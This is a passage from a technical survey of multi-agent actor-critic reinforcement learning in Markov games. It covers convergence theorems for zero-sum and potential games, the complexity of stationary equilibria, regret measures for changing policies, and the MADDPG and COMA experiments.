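| 10 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.175 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 45 |
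| 10,000 | 0.0021 | 455 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | about 45,000 |

Wei and colleagues prove two theorems. Write S for the number of states and e for the largest error in the estimated payoffs. The first theorem concerns the duality gap, which is the difference between what the second player's best response would concede to the first player and what the first player's best response would win. Stated without regard to sign, it is the total that the two players could gain by each switching to a best response, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Averaged over T iterations, the gap at the worst state is at most of order

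S √(log T / T) / (η (1 − γ)²) + S √e / (√η (1 − γ)²)

The second theorem covers the policies at the end of training. Their squared distance from the set of equilibria, averaged over states, is at most of order

S² / (η⁴ C⁴ (1 − γ)⁴ T) + e / (η C² (1 − γ)³)

where C is a positive constant that depends on the game. So the current policies converge, and nobody has to store or average old ones. This matters more than it did in matching pennies, because the standard argument for averaging policies fails in Markov games, where a player's expected return is no longer a simple linear function of its own policy.

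The proof follows the distance from equilibrium through one update. In a fixed matrix game, the optimistic step yields a reduction that outweighs the cost of the players' own movement, and the distance shrinks exponentially. In a Markov game two further costs appear, 8η²‖Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁‖² because the payoffs have just moved and 4η‖Qₜ − Q*‖ because they still differ from the equilibrium payoffs Q*. The shrinking critic weight controls the first cost. For the second, let Γₜ be the largest error in the payoffs. Wei and colleagues show that

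Γₜ₊₁ ≤ γ ( weighted average of past Γ + weighted regret )

where the regret measures how much better a player would have done with its equilibrium policy over the period the critic averages. If neither player has much regret, the average payoff is close to the equilibrium value, as in the example with states A and B, and the factor γ shrinks what error remains. The price is speed, since convergence is now of order 1/T instead of exponential.

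The theorems require actor steps no larger than

η ≤ 10⁻⁴ √( (1 − γ)⁵ / S )

For ten states and γ = 0.9, this is 10⁻⁷. If payoff estimates are exact, C = 1, and the unspecified numerical constants are ignored, the second bound is 10³⁴/T. The squared distance cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative until T is around 10³⁴. The theorem establishes that play converges but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

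At the permitted actor step of 10⁻⁷, the critic would remain close to current play for a very long time because the actors hardly move. The critic's weight stays above 10⁻⁷ for the first 210 million iterations. At iteration one million, the payoffs in V are on average 45,000 iterations old, but an actor can move a probability by only about 0.05 in that time. With larger actor steps, the critic really is slow relative to the actors, but the guarantee no longer applies.

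### Fresh responses, slow continuation values

The player's estimate for one of its own actions combines two kinds of information:

q(s, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ]

The weights π₋ᵢ(b | s) describe what the opponent does in this state now, while the values v(s′) describe what happens afterwards. Matching pennies has no later states, so slowing the critic could only make the information about the opponent's current play stale, which produced the outward spiral. Wei and colleagues keep the weights current and slow down only v, so each player responds to its opponent's latest policy in a game whose payoffs are nearly constant.

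A slow v still biases the actor's update relative to current play whenever the error in v differs between actions. In a zero-sum game this bias can be worth accepting, because the slow values move towards the minimax values while the values of current play may cycle. The argument depends on the slow values approaching the minimax values, and it doesn't carry over to games where different equilibria have different values.

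Slowing "the critic" therefore has different effects in different algorithms. An A2C-style agent uses the target r + γ v(s′), in which the sampled reward and next state already reflect the opponent's current action, so the agent can still respond to current play when v is updated slowly. If the actor instead relies on a learned table of action values, slowing the whole table makes its response stale as well. The algebra supports this distinction, but the theorems here don't cover A2C with neural networks.

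### Three other routes to equilibrium

In several other methods, each player also sees the state, its own action and its own reward, but not the opponent's actions. The methods differ in what they slow down.

Sayin and colleagues use two tables per player. A fast table of action values takes in the latest rewards, and a slow table of state values supplies the continuation values. The policy is a softmax of the fast table rather than a separate actor, the same arrangement that damped the motion in matching pennies. The players don't need to know that the game is zero-sum, or even that an opponent exists. If the softmax temperature settles at a positive level, the value estimates end up within a band around the equilibrium values, with a width proportional to that temperature. If the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, and play keeps visiting every state whatever the players do, the estimates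 converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1. The guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of past policies at each state and doesn't include a convergence rate.

The temperature schedule for exact convergence falls very slowly. In simulations of random games with five states, three actions and γ = 0.6, it starts at 0.07, and the formula gives 0.066 after a million visits to a state. The two tables' step sizes after c visits are c^−0.9 and 1/c, so after a million visits the faster table's step size is only four times the slower one's. The value estimates nevertheless approached the equilibrium values in 20 runs, which suggests that in small games the method works with much less separation between step sizes than the proof's limiting argument assumes.

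Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, go further and freeze the continuation values altogether. In an inner loop of K steps, each player updates its action values and moves its policy gradually towards their softmax, while v stays fixed. At the end of the loop, each player sets v(s) to its policy's average of the action values, and a new loop begins. The bound on the final policies' error is a sum of four parts:

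- the error from running only T rounds of value iteration, which falls roughly as ((1 + γ)/2)^T
- the error from stopping each inner loop after K steps
- the sampling noise, which is proportional to the square root of the step size when that is constant
- a permanent error from using softmax, proportional to τ/(1 − γ)²

Apart from the softmax error, halving the error takes about four times as many samples, compared with only twice as many in a game with one state. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the players keeping separate value tables. The first player's expected winnings need not equal the second's expected losses, so the game inside the loop isn't exactly zero-sum. They show that this mismatch shrinks by a factor of γ per round, apart from any error the action values add.

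The softmax error is a serious limitation because lowering the temperature τ to reduce it worsens the rest of the bound. For γ = 0.9 and two actions, the estimates can differ by up to 20, so softmax can give the less favoured action a probability as low as about exp(−20/τ). The permitted ratio of actor step to critic step shrinks at least as fast as the square of the smallest such probability. Ignoring a constant factor, the softmax error is about 69τ, so bringing it below 1 requires τ of about 0.014, which makes the probability of order 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. These are worst cases, and actual play could do far better, but the favourable sample count holds only for a fixed temperature. There may also be a limit to how fast such a permanent error can disappear. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that when players learn separately from their own payoffs in zero-sum games, guaranteed convergence of the policies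 themselves can be no faster than order T^(−1/4), compared with T^(−1/2) for their averages. After 100 million rounds, these rates give 0.01 and 0.0001, before constants.

A separate work, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaces the tables with parametric estimates, which larger games need. One set of parameters, w, learns quickly from new data. A second set, θ, follows it slowly,

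θ ← (1 − β) θ + β w

and determines the policy. Copies of both stay frozen during each inner loop and supply the continuation values, much like the target network in deep Q-learning. For estimates that are linear in their parameters, and under further assumptions, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) instead slow down one of the players. Both players use REINFORCE with complete returns, so there is no critic to go stale. They still need a remedy because exact values alone don't prevent cycling. The paper cites a 1990 result by Condon about games in which only one player moves in each state. Even with exact action values, play can cycle if both players run policy iteration, or if both switch to a best response in every episode,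 but it converges if one player runs policy iteration while the other gives a best response.

The gradient version imitates that pairing. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its worst-case result. For a target accuracy ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, the fast player's steps are about 32,000 times as large if the constants of proportionality are equal. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the episodes. The players also have to agree beforehand on who is slow, which is awkward when they are opponents.

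| Method | What moves slowly | What converges | What the players must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Continuation values | Both players' current policies | When to hold policies fixed for a batch |
| Sayin and colleagues | Continuation values | Value estimates and averaged policies | Nothing during play |
| Chen and colleagues, inner-loop method | Continuation values, frozen in each loop | Both current policies, up to the softmax error | The length of the loop |
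| Daskalakis and colleagues | One player's policy | The slow player's policies, on average | Who is slow |

Methods that update continuation values slowly can also be sensitive to differences between players. Sayin and Cetiner, in *On The Heterogeneity Of Independent Learning Dynamics In Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study fictitious play with slow values when the two players use different step sizes. They prove convergence if γ is less than the product of the ratios between the players' step sizes. At γ = 0.95, this condition allows only a small mismatch. The condition is sufficient, but play may well converge when it is not met.

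### One actor and two critics

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, give the two kinds of value information their own critics and put an actor between them. After each step, an agent that took action a in state s, received r and arrived in s′ updates its fast critic:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ] / π(a | s)

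The division by π(a | s) is the correction for rarely chosen actions that individual Q-learning uses. The actor then moves part of the way towards a response to the fast critic, in every state:

π(s) ← π(s) + β [ b(s) − π(s) ]

The response b(s) puts probability 1 − ε on the action with the highest estimate and spreads the remaining ε evenly over all actions. Finally the slow critic moves towards the value that the policy has according to the fast critic:

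v(s) ← v(s) + κ [ Σₐ π(a | s) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

At step k the three step sizes are

α = (k + 1)^(−ρ), β = (k + 1)^(−σ), κ = 1/(k + 1), with ½ < ρ < σ < 1

In the long run α is much larger than β, and β is much larger than κ. The fast critic can thus adapt to the opponent's current policy before that policy changes much, and the actors have time to approach an equilibrium of each state's matrix game before the continuation values change. The agents play π, which is itself a running average of past responses, so the method needs no separate averaging step at the end. It is close to fictitious play at every state, but the agents don't need to observe their opponents.

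#### What the proofs cover

In two-player zero-sum games, Donmez and colleagues show that, with probability 1, the most either player could gain by deviating eventually falls to at most

2ε max|r| / (1 − γ)²

Exploration causes this error. The analysis starts with an altered game in which each chosen action is replaced by a random one with probability ε. The policies, before this replacement is applied, converge to an exact equilibrium of the altered game, and the formula bounds the loss from using them in the original. The bound grows quickly with the horizon. With rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.002, it is 0.1 at γ = 0.8 but 40 at γ = 0.99, where no return can exceed 100. The zero-sum proof is only an outline that relies on the earlier analysis by Sayin and colleagues. It also assumes that every state can follow every other in a single step, whatever the agents do, which rules out most board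 games.

The second theorem, the main technical advance, gives the same error bound for any number of agents with identical rewards. Such games can have several equilibria with different values, so the zero-sum argument, which relies on repeated shrinking by γ, no longer applies. Donmez and colleagues show that the continuation values hardly ever fall. Each actor moves towards a response that scores at least as well as its current policy under the fast critic, so the shared value tends to rise, apart from errors that fade. Since the values can't rise for ever, they converge. The argument needs the ε-greedy response, because a softmax response can score lower than the current policy. It also doesn't imply that the agents find the best equilibrium. Work on potential games, which include these shared-reward games, often relies on fast critics.

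Here an actor that follows a stale fast critic's wrong estimates may lower the shared value. The theorem therefore adds two conditions, σ ≥ 1.5ρ and ρ + σ > 1.5. The proof's bound on the fast critic's tracking error shrinks like k^(0.5 − ρ), so for ρ = 0.6 it falls only fivefold over ten million steps.

One step of the proof, which concludes that the agents' separate continuation values come into agreement at a rate of 1/k, looks too strong. The recursion behind it multiplies a uniform disagreement by about 1 − (1 − γ)/k at each step, so the disagreement shrinks only like k^−(1 − γ). The rest of the argument still seems to work if σ is also greater than γ, as it was in the experiments.

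#### What the experiments tested

Donmez and colleagues tested the method on random games with three states, three actions per agent and γ = 0.8. The zero-sum games had two agents and the identical-interest games had three. Over ten million steps and ten trials, the average gain from deviating fell below the theoretical limit of 0.1 in both kinds of game. The results were comparable to those of Sayin and colleagues' method in the zero-sum games and of another decentralised method in the identical-interest games. The figure for Sayin and colleagues' method is for average play, because that method has no actor.

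The step sizes in these runs, however, didn't follow the order in the proofs, where the slow critic's step is eventually smaller than the actor's. The actor used (k + 1)^−0.95 and the slow critic 10/(k + 1), capped at 1. The factor of 10 doesn't change the order in the limit, but it keeps the slow critic's step above the actor's until k reaches about 10²⁰. At the end of the runs, the fast critic's step was about 63 times the slow critic's, which was about 4.5 times the actor's. The experiments thus support separating fresh responses from slower continuation values, but they don't test whether continuation values should also be slower than the actor. No run changes only the slow critic's speed, so the experiments can't show how much of the stability comes from it.

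## Shared-interest and general games: keeping value estimates current

Slowly updated continuation values suit zero-sum games because these games have minimax values for the estimates to approach. Shared-interest games have no such fixed target, so their convergence proofs often return to the single-agent order, in which critics update faster than actors.

### Games with a potential

A Markov potential game is a Markov game in which a single function Φ, the potential, reflects every agent's gains. If agent i alone changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′, then in every state

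Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

If all agents receive the same reward, their common value is the potential. A game can also have a potential when rewards differ, as in one-state congestion games, where drivers with different destinations slow each other down on shared roads.

Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players win 1 if the coins match and both lose 1 if they differ. With x and y as before, both expect 4xy. If the first player shows heads 90% of the time and the second 10%, each expects −0.64 and would do better by moving towards the other. If both switch sides completely, their coins never match and the payoff falls to −1. If both move by one percentage point, the payoff rises by 0.0316. Each move alone would add 0.016, so moving at the same time gains only 0.0004 less than the sum of the separate gains. This shortfall shrinks with the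 square of the step size, while the gain shrinks in proportion to the step size, so slow actors with accurate values raise the potential almost as reliably as a lone agent raises its own return.

Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, turn this into an algorithm for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. After each step, the critic updates its estimate for the action taken:

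q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Σ_b πᵢ(b | s′) q(s′, b) − q(s, a) ]

The actor then moves a fraction β of the way towards the action with the highest estimate. The ratio βᵢ/αⱼ of player i's actor step size to player j's critic step size must go to zero for every pair of players i and j, so each actor must learn slowly relative to every player's critic. This keeps one agent's critic from falling behind when other agents take large steps. By the theorem, the tracking error vanishes and the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1.

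Once the critics' estimates match the current policies, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. It stops rising only when no player can gain this way. This argument fails in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so proofs there rely on the errors in the minimax values shrinking by a factor of γ. The potential argument does not show which equilibrium the players reach, and the theorem gives no convergence rate.

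The theorem also looks slightly too strong. Each player takes a random action with a fixed probability, so the critics estimate values against opponents who sometimes act at random. The estimates should therefore settle near, but not exactly at, the values of the policies without exploration. The exploration error in Donmez and colleagues' result for identical rewards has the same cause.

Fast critics may not be essential, however. In the shared version of matching pennies, give gradient players the same lagging critics as before, now with m tracking 4y and n tracking 4x. The difference between the players, x − y, then follows

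λ² + αλ + 4ηα = 0

Both roots have negative real parts for every positive α and η, so the disagreement dies out however slow the critics are. If α is below 16η, the disagreement oscillates as it shrinks. Critic lag, which drove the zero-sum players away from equilibrium, only delays agreement here.

### One algorithm for both kinds of game

Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for games with many states. They show that Wei and colleagues' algorithm, which combines optimistic gradient steps with a slow critic, also converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with identical rewards. The critic's weights can follow any non-increasing schedule that stays below 1/6 and has an infinite sum, provided the actor's steps are small enough. The players don't need to know whether they are partners or opponents. Ordinary policy gradient, by contrast, works in potential games but can diverge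 even in one-state zero-sum games.

Ding and colleagues obtain a finite-time guarantee in both kinds of game by setting the critic's weight at iteration t to 1/(6t^(1/3)). The players' combined gain from deviating, averaged over T iterations, is then at most of order T^(−1/6). If the bound were T^(−1/6) alone, reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million iterations. The bound also has other factors, and for γ = 0.9 the horizon factor alone multiplies it by more than 3,000.

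This schedule is a compromise. At iteration one million, the payoffs in the critic are about 600 iterations old on average, compared with about 45,000 under Wei and colleagues' schedule at γ = 0.9. The result covers two players with value tables and exact expected payoffs, and only games where their interests fully agree or fully conflict, not the mixed-motive games in between.

For potential games with any number of players, Ding and colleagues use a different algorithm that refits the critic for every policy. The players hold their policies fixed for a batch of rounds, estimate action values by linear regression on the observed returns, and then update their policies. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. The actor update also leaves out the factor in the usual gradient that slows learning in rarely visited states. In a test game with a congestion problem in every state,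 this method converged with a step size of 0.002, while standard projected gradient ascent failed to converge with step sizes of 0.001 or above.

### Why stationary equilibria are hard to reach in general

Most games are neither zero-sum nor potential games, and computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-hard even when the game has only one state. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding it, and an efficient method for any PPAD-hard problem would solve them all. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that Markov games inherit this difficulty because they include one-state games as a special case.

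In games with one state, a coarse correlated equilibrium is an easier target. A mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player its part, and no player can gain by committing beforehand to a fixed action instead of following the mediator. Linear programming finds these equilibria efficiently, and the average play of learners with vanishing regret approaches them.

The obvious extension to several states uses one fixed distribution over joint actions in each state. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved that computing even an approximate stationary equilibrium of this kind is PPAD-hard. The result holds with only two players who take turns, and with the discount factor and accuracy fixed. It applies to equilibria in which no player can gain by changing strategy, whatever the starting state. For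 a looser version that averages over starting states, hardness at fixed accuracy depends on a conjecture called PCP for PPAD. OpenAI has since announced a proof of the conjecture, which would make the looser version hard too. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions the announcement but still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) extended the hardness result to games where one player controls all the transitions. In the construction for the stricter version, that player's action doesn't affect its own immediate reward, so its choices depend only on differences in continuation values. The hardness holds even at a discount factor of 1/16, so it doesn't depend on a long horizon.

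Unless every PPAD problem has an efficient solution, these results rule out any learning algorithm that reliably finds a stationary equilibrium of every Markov game in polynomial time. If such an algorithm existed, a computer could simulate all the players and solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. A better critic wouldn't help, because computing exact values for fixed policies is easy when the game is known.

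The results imply much less about a particular training run. They concern worst-case games built to encode logic circuits, and they don't rule out convergence that takes exponentially long. They also apply only to stationary policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning equilibria whose policies also depend on the time step, if the players share a source of random numbers. Farina and colleagues note that in games with a single controller, efficient learning is possible if a shared random seed picks each player's whole policy at the start. It remains open whether efficient no-regret learning against fixed stationary policies is possible in general discounted games.

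Neither way of avoiding the problem applies to ordinary actor-critic agents, which revise their policies as data arrive. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) studies which guarantees still hold when such agents' policies may never settle.

### An investment game

The main example has two firms and two states, low and high. Each firm earns 1 per step in the high state and nothing in the low state, and pays 0.5 whenever it invests. In the low state, the chance of moving to the high state is one third for each firm that invests. In the high state, the chance of staying there is three quarters whatever the firms do, so investing there has no benefit. The discount factor is 0.8.

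In the low state, investing raises a firm's chance of reaching the high state by a third, regardless of what the other firm does at that moment. The gain from investing is therefore

−0.5 + 0.8 × ⅓ × [ V(high) − V(low) ]

The other firm matters only through the continuation values. If neither firm ever invests, the values are 2.5 and 0, and investing would gain about 0.17. If the second firm starts investing at every opportunity in the low state while the first still doesn't invest, the first firm's values become 3.5 and 2, and investing would lose it 0.1. A critic with the old values still estimates a gain from investing, and observing the second firm's current actions doesn't correct the error.

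A firm gains by investing in the low state exactly when the other firm invests there less than half the time. This gives three stationary Nash equilibria. In two of them, one firm always invests in the low state and the other never does. In the third, both invest there half the time.

### Regret along a changing path

Regret is harder to define in a Markov game than in a one-state game, because a different policy would have led to different states, and the other agents would have learned from different data. We can't tell from the recorded history what would have happened under that policy.

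D'Andrea and Light avoid this problem with a measure they call adaptive Markov coarse regret. For a joint policy π, the gain from playing action b once in state s is

Aᵢ(π; s, b) = E[ Qᵢ(s, b, a₋ᵢ; π) ] − Vᵢ(s; π)

where the others draw a₋ᵢ from their current policies and everyone follows π afterwards. The measure adds up these gains over all visits to a state, using the joint policy in force at each visit, and picks the single action that would have gained most in hindsight:

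G(T) = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₛ max( 0, max_b Σ_{t: sₜ = s} Aᵢ(πₜ; s, b) )

A small G means that no player could have gained much on average by always playing one particular action in one particular state. The continuation values are those that would result if every player stopped learning after the current step, which is a reasonable approximation only if policies change slowly.

The actors can't compute the true gains, so they work with the critics' estimates. Let Rᵢₛ(T) be player i's regret in state s according to those estimates. Let eₜ be the largest tracking error in any player's value tables at step t, and N the number of players. D'Andrea and Light prove that

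| G(T) − (1/T) Σᵢ Σₛ Rᵢₛ(T) | ≤ (2N/T) Σₜ eₜ

The factor of 2 arises because each gain is a difference between two values, and the critic can be wrong about both. With two players and an average tracking error of 0.05, critic error adds at most 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 to G. If the actors' average regret is 0.03, G is at most 0.23. Making the actors better at following their critics therefore can't guarantee a G below 0.2 unless the critics improve too.

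The bound can be pessimistic because an error common to all actions cancels when the actions are compared. A critic that is 0.05 too high everywhere gives the same bound of 0.2 but does no harm. In the investment example, the old values were too low by 2 in the low state and by 1 in the high state, but only the error of 1 in their difference affected the decision.

Policies can keep changing even when G is small. In ordinary matching pennies, gradient players with exact values keep circling the equilibrium, but neither fixed action would have beaten their play on average, so their G goes to zero. D'Andrea and Light show that if the policies do converge, every state keeps a positive share of the visits, and G goes to zero, then the limit is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

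### Tracking policies that may never settle

The theorem leaves two tasks, which are keeping regret low in each state and keeping the critic current. In the actor-critic algorithm that D'Andrea and Light propose, each player observes the state, everyone's actions, its own reward and the next state. It doesn't see the others' policies, rewards or learning rules. Its critic has one table for joint actions and one for states:

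q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]
v(s) ← v(s) + κ [ Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) q(s, b, a₋ᵢ) − v(s) ]

Here a is the joint action, and a₋ᵢ is the other players' most recent actions. The actor receives the estimates q(s, b, a₋ᵢ) for all of its own actions b, including those it didn't take. It can use any standard no-regret rule whose policy changes slowly enough, such as multiplicative weights or projected gradient ascent, and different players can use different rules.

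Both critic step sizes shrink like n^(−b) and the actor's shrinks like n^(−c), with ½ < b < c < 1, where n counts visits to the relevant table entry. A rarely visited entry can therefore fall far behind even though its step size is large. Random exploration prevents this if random play can eventually lead from any state to any other. In the version with the strongest tracking guarantee, the exploration rate is 1/log(e + t), which is still about 7% after a million steps.

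The proof divides training into blocks, each long enough for every critic entry to receive a substantial update and short enough that the policies barely move. Over each block, the tracking error shrinks to a fixed fraction of its starting size, plus small terms from policy movement, noise and exploration. These terms fade, so the tracking error goes to zero with probability 1. The proof relies on the policies moving slowly, but they don't have to converge.

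The finite-time guarantee is weak. With a faster-shrinking exploration rate, the expected value of G falls at least as fast as T^(−r) for any r below

1 / (2N(d + 1) + 4)

where d is the largest number of steps needed to get from one state to another under random play. In the investment game, N = 2 and d = 1, so the limit is 1/12, and halving the bound takes more than 4,000 times as many steps. With ten players and d = 5 the limit is 1/124. The exponent is so small because the critic must see every joint action in every state, and random exploration rarely produces a particular combination when there are many players.

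D'Andrea and Light also analyse a version of REINFORCE in which all players hold their policies fixed during each episode, so each return is a fresh sample from the current joint policy. Each player needs to see only the states and its own actions and rewards. G falls at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. Both rates are upper bounds, so they don't show that REINFORCE would learn faster in practice. This version of REINFORCE also requires all players to update at the same time.

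### The equilibrium that remains

When G goes to zero under either algorithm, the record of states and policies approaches what D'Andrea and Light call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. This can be described with a mediator who secretly draws one joint policy from that record. Players then find themselves in each state as often as the drawn policy visits it, and they see the state but not the policy. At equilibrium, no player gains on average by committing to a fixed action in that state, given that play follows the drawn policy afterwards. In a one-state game, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium.

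In the investment game, suppose the two firms' probabilities of investing in the low state are equally likely to be (⅔, 0) or (0, ⅔). By investing for certain, the first firm would gain about 0.04 in the first case and lose the same amount in the second. Since it can't tell which case applies, it would gain nothing on average, and this mixture of policies is an equilibrium in the weaker sense.

Each firm invests a third of the time on average, but it wouldn't be an equilibrium for both to invest with a fixed probability of one third, because either firm would gain by investing more. Averaging the policies of trained agents can therefore remove the property the theorem guarantees.

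The weaker notion also gives less precise predictions. The firms' investment probabilities in the low state sum to exactly 1 at all three stationary Nash equilibria, whereas the average sum can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.41 under the weaker notion. A given algorithm may stay within a much smaller range, but D'Andrea and Light prove that every equilibrium of the weaker kind can arise from some learners with vanishing regret and vanishing average tracking error, so those two properties alone can't narrow the prediction.

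Approximate stationary equilibria become attainable when no single agent has much influence on the next state, as when many users share a resource that depends on their average consumption. An agent's choice then depends little on differences between continuation values. D'Andrea and Light show that the recorded frequencies of joint actions in each state then form an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. If each of N agents can shift the next-state probabilities by at most 1/N, the error at γ = 0.9 is at most 18/N, or 0.18 for 100 agents, on a scale where the best possible return is 1. With 100 agents and two actions each, the actor-critic version would need 2¹⁰⁰ table entries per state, so only the REINFORCE version is practical at that size.

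## MADDPG and COMA: critics that see every agent's actions

The critic table in D'Andrea and Light's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of agents. A neural network can take all agents' actions as inputs instead, and the number of inputs grows only linearly. MADDPG and COMA, two actor-critic methods published by separate groups in 2017, use this kind of critic. During training, the critic sees all agents' actions and usually their observations too, while each actor sees only its own observations. After training, the agents need only their actors. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

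MADDPG and COMA are now used mainly as baselines for newer methods. MADDPG is based on the argument that the environment is stationary for a critic that takes every agent's actions as input. That argument is still common, but it is only partly right.

### How MADDPG works

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced MADDPG, which extends the single-agent method DDPG. In DDPG, the actor outputs one definite action instead of probabilities, and the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to that action shows which way to change it. In MADDPG, agent i has an actor μᵢ(oᵢ), where oᵢ is its own observation, and a critic qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), where x usually contains all agents' observations. Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards can differ or conflict.

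Training repeats five steps:

1. The agents act, with some noise for exploration, and store the observations, actions, rewards and next observations in a replay buffer that holds a million transitions.
2. After every 100 new transitions, each agent samples from the buffer and computes a target for its critic:
 y = rᵢ + γ q′ᵢ(x′, μ′₁(o′₁), …, μ′_N(o′_N))
3. The critic's estimate for the stored joint action moves towards y.
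4. The actor moves in the direction ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) ∇ qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aᵢ, …, a_N), where the second gradient is with respect to aᵢ. Agent i's action comes from its current actor, and the other actions come from the buffer.
5. Slow copies of all the networks, q′ and μ′, move 1% of the way towards the current ones.

The target in step 2 uses the next actions that the slow copies of the actors would choose, not the ones the agents took at the time. These copies are about 100 updates old on average. An old transition remains a valid sample for the critic because the joint action determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state, whichever policies chose it. Independent learners have to reweight or discard such data.

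Step 4 is less safe. In matching pennies, a centralised critic can have exact values for all four payoffs, but the actor still evaluates its choice against the opponent's stored actions. Once the buffer is full, those actions are on average 5,000 updates old. The actor is therefore responding to the opponent's past play, much like the gradient players that moved away from equilibrium because their critics lagged.

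Lowe and colleagues also trained ensembles, in which each agent keeps several policies, each with its own buffer, and picks one at random for every episode. This discourages opponents from specialising against a single policy. In a task where an adversary tries to reach a hidden target, an adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55 frames per episode at the target when playing single-policy agents, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary.

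### What the MADDPG experiments measured

The experiments used a simple two-dimensional world of moving agents and landmarks. In the communication task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the target, and a listener has to go there. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target 84% of the time, compared with 32% for independent DDPG agents, 17% for an ordinary actor-critic and 14% for REINFORCE. Listeners trained with the independent methods learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks.

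In the competitive tasks, Lowe and colleagues matched the two methods against each other. The column headings list the cooperating team first and its opponent second. In predator-prey, the predators are the cooperating team.

| Task and measure | MADDPG v MADDPG | MADDPG v DDPG | DDPG v MADDPG | DDPG v DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches per episode, prey 30% faster | 11.0 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
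| Catches per episode, prey 100% faster | 0.202 | 0.405 | 0.298 | 0.321 |
| Hiding a target from an adversary, team's lead in success rate | 55.2 points | 75.8 points | 9.9 points | 36.1 points |
| Sending a secret message, receiver's lead over eavesdropper | 44.4 points | 52.4 points | 1.0 point | 25.1 points |

MADDPG did better than DDPG in every direct match. With the fastest prey, however, DDPG predators caught MADDPG prey more often than MADDPG predators did. The predator-prey figures come from only three training runs.

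These results don't show that MADDPG's advantage came from removing non-stationarity, because its critics had the other agents' observations as well as their actions. Lowe and colleagues suspect a different cause in the communication task, where a speaker that sends the right signal is penalized if the listener goes the wrong way. This makes it hard to assign credit even when neither policy is changing.

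### COMA's counterfactual advantage

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, addressed this credit problem directly. COMA is for teams that share one reward, so a single critic q(s, a) serves all the agents. Agent i's actor learns from the advantage

Aᵢ(s, a) = q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | oᵢ) q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

where oᵢ now stands for the agent's whole history of observations and actions. The sum is the team's expected return if agent i had drawn its action afresh while everyone else did the same as before. Since this baseline doesn't depend on the action agent i took, a stale critic can bias the average update only through the first term. Foerster and colleagues' convergence proof uses the single-agent theory and requires the actors to learn more slowly than the critic.

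"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small StarCraft battles against the game's built-in AI, with 35 training runs per method. The table shows the average percentage of battles won.

| Critic | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, state values | 47 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| Independent, action values | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
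| Central, state values only | 83 | 67 | 65 | 36 |
| Central, action values with an ordinary baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

The central state-value critic takes the state of the whole battlefield as input, but none of the agents' actions. With three marines, this extra state information accounts for most of the improvement over independent critics, but with five, most of the gain comes from the counterfactual baseline. So part of the apparent benefit of conditioning on other agents' actions comes from using state information hidden from individual agents.

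### What seeing the actions fixes

Lowe and colleagues base their stationarity claim on the identity

T(s′ | s, a, π) = T(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a, π′)

which holds for any two sets of policies π and π′. It covers a single transition. The value that the critic estimates, Qᵢ(s, a; π), also includes the continuation value, which still depends on everyone's policies.

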